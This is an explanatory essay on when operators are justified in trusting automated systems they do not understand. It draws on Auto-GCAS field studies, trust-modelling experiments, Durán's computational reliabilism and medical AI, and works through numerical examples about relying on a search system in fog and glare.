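1. Operators should rely only on systems they have reason to trust.
2. They have reason to trust a system only if they understand it.
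3. They can understand a system only if it is transparent.
4. Operators should therefore rely only on transparent systems.

The argument is valid as long as "trust" and "understand" keep the same meanings throughout. "Trust" has to mean trust justified by the system's actual performance. If it meant a feeling of confidence, the argument would fail, because people feel confident in lifts and airliners whose workings they have never studied. The measured correlation between a system's explainability and its users' trust is also weak, at about 0.19. "Understand" is more ambiguous, since it can mean knowing that a detector misses swimmers in fog or knowing how its network turns pixels into a score.

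### Reasons without guarantees

Operators need some reason to trust the systems they rely on, but that reason can't amount to proof. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete. For example, an auditor can check a company's accounts, but investors then have to trust the auditor.

Whether to rely on a system also depends on the alternatives. An operator who expects a landing aid to fail one time in five should still use it if landing by hand would fail one time in three, even though the operator has little reason to feel confident in the aid. So the opening claim works best as a comparison: operators should rely on a system when they have reason to expect better results from it than from anything else they could do in time.

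Trust is also specific to a particular job. O'Neill points out in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that she might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. She thinks we should aim for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust" rather than more trust, since the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. This means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the relevant matter. A machine can be competent and reliable, but honesty has to be judged in the people who describe it. The 737 MAX's pilots couldn't judge whether to trust MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

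O'Neill also doubts what people say about their own trust. Many tell pollsters they distrust an industry but keep buying its products. Their behaviour is better evidence, though only when they have a choice. An operator who can't switch a system off doesn't show trust by leaving it on.

### A system that takes the controls

US fighter pilots can turn off the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in flight. The system prevents crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out under high g-forces. When it detects an imminent collision, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands control back.

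Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that earlier systems, which mainly gave warnings, hadn't solved the problem because they were prone to false alarms and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. But taking control from a conscious pilot in combat could also be dangerous, so the designers ranked three principles for the system: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then avoid the ground.

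To find out when a takeover would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The system has to act after an automatic pull-up stops being a nuisance, but before the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would clear the ground. The time between these two points is called the *nuisance budget*.

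Earlier designers had measured nuisance by height, which works badly because aircraft descend at very different speeds. A system triggered at 300 metres would act ten seconds before impact if the aircraft were descending at 30 metres a second, but only two seconds before if it were descending at 150. Pilots would find ten seconds far too early, and two seconds might be too late.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about what had built their trust. Avoiding false alarms mattered most. One reason is that pilots can experience needless takeovers far more often than rescues. Suppose a pilot comes within seconds of an accidental crash once in 50,000 flights, and the system takes over needlessly once in 500. Pilots would then experience 100 needless takeovers for every rescue, and most would never experience a rescue.

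The test pilots also valued the system's reliability, as its designers aimed to prevent close to 98 per cent of such crashes, and its pull-up, which matched their own training. They also liked one form of transparency, a pair of chevrons on the head-up display that move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of takeover. The chevrons let pilots see when the system is about to act, but don't explain how it predicts a collision.

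### What the saves can and can't prove

Auto GCAS went into regular service in F-16s, and its first credited save was over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. In a case described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, an allied pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the aircraft rolled upright by itself. The pilot did not need to understand the system when it acted, though the decision to leave it on had been made earlier.

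In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and concluded that the pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. That trust reflected the system's reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, and a healthy scepticism. Pilots also said that an activation didn't damage their reputation, which the researchers hadn't expected. A pilot who feared embarrassment might have switched the system off even if it worked well.

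Some pilots put the system's faults down to hardware problems. This might be a sensible diagnosis, or it might protect their confidence in software that was partly to blame, and interviews alone can't settle which. The record of saves is also limited because it includes only successes. To judge whether pilots trust the system the right amount, researchers also need to know the number of needless takeovers and the number of crashes the system failed to prevent.

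Both studies raise the concern that pilots might use the chevrons, which show how close the system is to taking over, to fly lower or more aggressively. If the system stops 98 per cent of threatened crashes, pilots would have to get into fifty times as many to cancel the whole benefit, which seems very unlikely. But the 98 per cent refers to past accidents, and pilots who deliberately fly close to the limit may get into situations that those accidents don't represent. Even an accurate and popular display can therefore make the system's past performance a worse guide to its future performance.

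Auto-GCAS is good evidence that pilots can come to trust a system without following its calculations, but weaker evidence that they need no understanding at all. The pilots knew what it was for, roughly when it would act and what manoeuvre it would fly, and the test pilots had experienced it in trials. Engineers could also investigate and correct the system, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that its test team still checks fixes for problems found in the field.

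### The same record, different levels of trust

People differ in how their trust grows with a system's performance. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 km across. Participants could widen the formation to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors better. They reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, in steps of five percentage points, and did subtractions as a second task.

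The researchers then fitted a simple model of each person's trust:

T(next) = A × T(now) + B × P + G

Here T is trust, and P is how well the search has been going recently compared with its longer-term rate. A determines how much of the present level of trust carries over, B is the weight on performance, and G is a constant. The model uses one set of values for A, B and G when P is negative and another when P is zero or above, so trust can fall and rise at different speeds.

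Williams and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups. They called 59 per cent "ambivalent", because their trust carried over about equally in good and bad spells. Another 33 per cent were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8 per cent, or about four people, were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. In the pessimistic group, A was 0.988 in bad spells and 0.997 in good ones. If P stayed at zero in the formula, trust would take about 57 updates to move halfway to its resting level when A was 0.988, and about 230 when A was 0.997.

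The groups are tentative. The fitted weight on performance was negative for the pessimistic group, which would mean that a search going better than usual directly lowered their trust, and this is hard to reconcile with the label "pessimistic". People may also have reacted differently in their second session, since models fitted to individuals in the first session sometimes predicted the second worse than group models did. Even so, the study makes it unlikely that a single rule describes how a system's good or bad record affects trust. Two operators could watch the same aircraft for a month and end up with quite different levels of trust, in which case at least one of them would trust it too much or too little.

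Explanations can also change how much people trust a system without giving them better grounds for that trust. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which a robot led people to a meeting room in a virtual building, then offered to guide them to an exit when an emergency began. If the robot had made mistakes on the way to the room, people tended not to follow it. An explanation or apology immediately after the mistake made no difference. The same message given just before people decided whether to follow the robot restored their trust completely, although its timing had no bearing on whether the robot could find the exit.

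### Trust from results and trust from seeing

Operators who trust a machine for different reasons may use that trust differently. In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) tested this by having 32 people work with a simulated swarm, a large group of robots that move and act together. The researchers varied how reliable the swarm was and how much of its workings participants could see.

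People who trusted the swarm more relied on it more and responded faster, whether their trust came from its reliability or its transparency. But people with more reliability-based trust rejected fewer of the swarm's errors, while those with more transparency-based trust rejected more. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, their account of the study, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) also report that trust built on reliability increased reliance more than trust built on transparency did.

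A plausible reason is that a record of 95 successes in 100 applies equally to every recommendation, so it can't help an operator pick out the five bad ones, whereas a display that changes from case to case might.

Hussein and colleagues conclude that transparency is a necessary design requirement when people have to take part in a swarm's decisions, especially if the swarm is highly reliable. Correlations among 32 people are too weak to show that it is necessary, because participants who paid closer attention may have both learned more from the display and caught more errors. Tatasciore and colleagues combined six vehicle experiments and found that fuller displays didn't help people reject more bad advice. Researchers also disagree about whether trust links reliability to reliance. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of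 Human–Swarm Interactions*, note that some earlier experiments support this theory and others contradict it.

An experiment by Eloy and colleagues suggests that operators' trust depends on both a system's reliability and its transparency. Nineteen pairs of students worked with a software agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. Both factors significantly affected the students' trust, and the agent's explanations didn't make the work more mentally demanding.

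### Can a reliable black box be a good reason?

Trust can grow for bad reasons, so explaining how it grows doesn't settle whether a person who can't follow a process is ever justified in relying on its results. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, consider computer simulations so opaque that nobody could check all the relevant steps in a human lifetime, even with full access to them. If justification required checking every step, scientists would not be justified in believing most of what their simulations produce. Durán and Formanek think this conclusion is wrong, so they reject the requirement too.

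Their alternative is *computational reliabilism*, the view that people are justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it. They can learn that a process is reliable from evidence outside it. Durán and Formanek name four sources, which are easy to apply to the search drone's route planner:

- Verification and validation: engineers check that the program does its calculations correctly and compare its predicted landing charge with the actual charge after real flights.
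- Robustness analysis: they vary the assumptions, such as the wind, and see whether the results hold up.
- A history of successes and failures: they look at how the same methods have performed in other aircraft.
- Expert knowledge: people who know about batteries, weather and rescue work help to design and judge the planner.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this approach to machine learning. On his account, a reliable process would usually give the right result across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, so a good score so far is not enough to show reliability. Evidence of reliability comes from technical performance, a proper connection to scientific knowledge, and other people's efforts to test and criticise the system.

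Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had picked up a real difference between the two sets. Durán argues that this still gives nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about either.

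Durán thinks that looking inside the network wouldn't have provided the missing reason. It might show that the distance between the eyes affected the score, but that is only another fact about how the network reached its answer. He concedes in a footnote, however, that an explanation could help people notice that a classifier ignores the factors that matter.

Evidence from outside a system can also give people reason to distrust it, even if they haven't read its code. Durán's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors gave patients overdoses. Its makers hadn't tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent harm if the software failed.

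### The lesson from medicine

Doctors can justifiably rely on a treatment without knowing how it works, because clinical trials can show that it is effective. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain.

A clear and convincing explanation can also mislead, because it can be wrong. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades partly on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

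Some writers conclude that choosing a readable medical model over a more accurate opaque one could be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend readable models in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, partly because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. This preference can affect results. Suppose doctors alone are right 80 per cent of the time, an opaque model 90 per cent and a readable one 87 per cent. If doctors follow the opaque model in a random half of cases and their own judgement in the rest, they will be right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent if they always follow the readable one.

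The case for the readable model then depends on whether doctors would keep rejecting the opaque one. Better evidence of its accuracy might change their minds, as flight testing did with Auto-GCAS. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' working knowledge of a model and the accuracy of their decisions with it. Haag's meta-analysis is consistent with some gain of this kind, but only a small one on average.

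### When the record no longer applies

The best objection to relying on a system's record is that it describes the past. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or came close to, the judgement of local clinicians. This disagreement shows that the American results weren't enough to justify using the system there, though it doesn't prove that the system was wrong. Durán accepts this and says some systems may be reliable only locally.

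Changing the software causes a similar problem. Lyons, Clark and colleagues note that some military and civil safety rules imply that safety-critical software must always give the same output for the same input. A program that adapts in service breaks this requirement, and so does a swimmer detector that engineers retrain between flights.

Reliabilists can reply that a good record includes tests under varied conditions and fresh tests after every change. This is fair in principle, but nobody can test every condition, and rare ones take a long time to turn up. Knowing how a system works can fill some of the gaps. A pilot who knows that a collision-avoidance system relies on stored terrain data can predict that it won't react to a new mast, even if no aircraft has ever encountered one.

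The strongest argument for understanding how a system works is that it can help an operator predict the system's limits. This argument applies best to systems with a mechanism simple enough to reason about. The available explanation of a large neural network may not accurately reflect how the network works, and an operator who relies on it might confidently predict the wrong limits. Engineers could still use the explanation to decide which conditions to test next.

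### Six clear days and one foggy one

An operator can know a system's limits without knowing how it works. In an example with invented numbers, a search system succeeds 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent of the time in fog. The weather is clear on six days in seven. An operator searching manually succeeds 80 per cent of the time in either condition.

| Policy | Clear | Fog | Overall |
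|---|---|---|---|
| Always use manual control | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always rely on the system | 95% | 60% | 90% |
| Rely on it in clear weather, take over in fog | 95% | 80% | 93% |

The second result is (6 × 95 + 60) ÷ 7 = 90, and the third is (6 × 95 + 80) ÷ 7, or about 92.9. An operator who knows only that the system works 90 per cent of the time should always rely on it, because 90 is better than 80. To do better, the operator needs to know that the system is poor in fog, that manual control is better there, and that today is foggy. The operator can know all of this without knowing how the system recognises a swimmer.

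The operator doesn't have to judge the weather perfectly either. Taking over raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points on a foggy day and lowers it by 15 on a clear one. Someone who takes over on four foggy days in five and one clear day in ten succeeds 91 per cent of the time. But clear days are six times as common as foggy ones, so an operator who takes over on more than about 22 per cent of them will do worse than one who always relies on the system, even if they also take over on every foggy day.

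Suppose that engineers then retrain the system. It now succeeds 95 per cent of the time in fog, but only 60 per cent in low sun, which glares off the water on one of the six clear days each week. Its overall success rate is still 90 per cent. An operator who keeps to the old rule takes over unnecessarily in fog and relies on the system in glare. The combined success rate is (5 × 95 + 80 + 60) ÷ 7, or about 88 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for an operator who always relies on the system. The update made the operator's previously correct knowledge harmful, and nobody could have detected this from the overall average, which did not change.

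### Where knowledge of limits comes from

Understanding in this practical sense doesn't always require a transparent system. An operator can learn from a test report or a training flight that the system does badly in fog, and can see fog through a window or in a weather report. Testers should create or seek out foggy conditions, because waiting for 20 foggy days would take about 140 days of flying.

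Some limits are harder to see from outside. If ice covers a sensor or the navigation signal becomes unreliable, the operator may depend on the system to report it. The system then has to be transparent about its condition, but the signal it gives can be very simple. Eloy and colleagues describe a driving experiment by Kunze and colleagues in which a simulated heartbeat showed how certain an automated car was. Drivers who had the heartbeat took over significantly faster before a collision than drivers who didn't. They could tell from it when to be ready, even though it didn't explain why the car was uncertain.

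A warning that depends on a system recognising its own limits is useless when the system is confidently wrong, so operators need some evidence that doesn't come from the system. Lyons, Clark and colleagues propose training operators in increasingly difficult scenarios, including ones with degraded communications, to show them how the system behaves as conditions get worse. They expect operators to judge a system's trustworthiness more accurately if they understand its functions and can recognise when it is approaching its limits.

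O'Neill advises anyone who wants to be trusted to provide evidence that other people can use. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a reason to trust it even though they learn nothing about how it makes or buys socks. A drone maker could similarly publish its drones' failures in each kind of weather and agree to pay for searches the system gets wrong.

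But more disclosure isn't always more useful. O'Neill recalls a midwife who complained that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. A crew with ten minutes before launch could read one page that gives the success rates in clear weather, fog and glare. The page could also give the date of the last software update and show which rates the engineers have measured again since.
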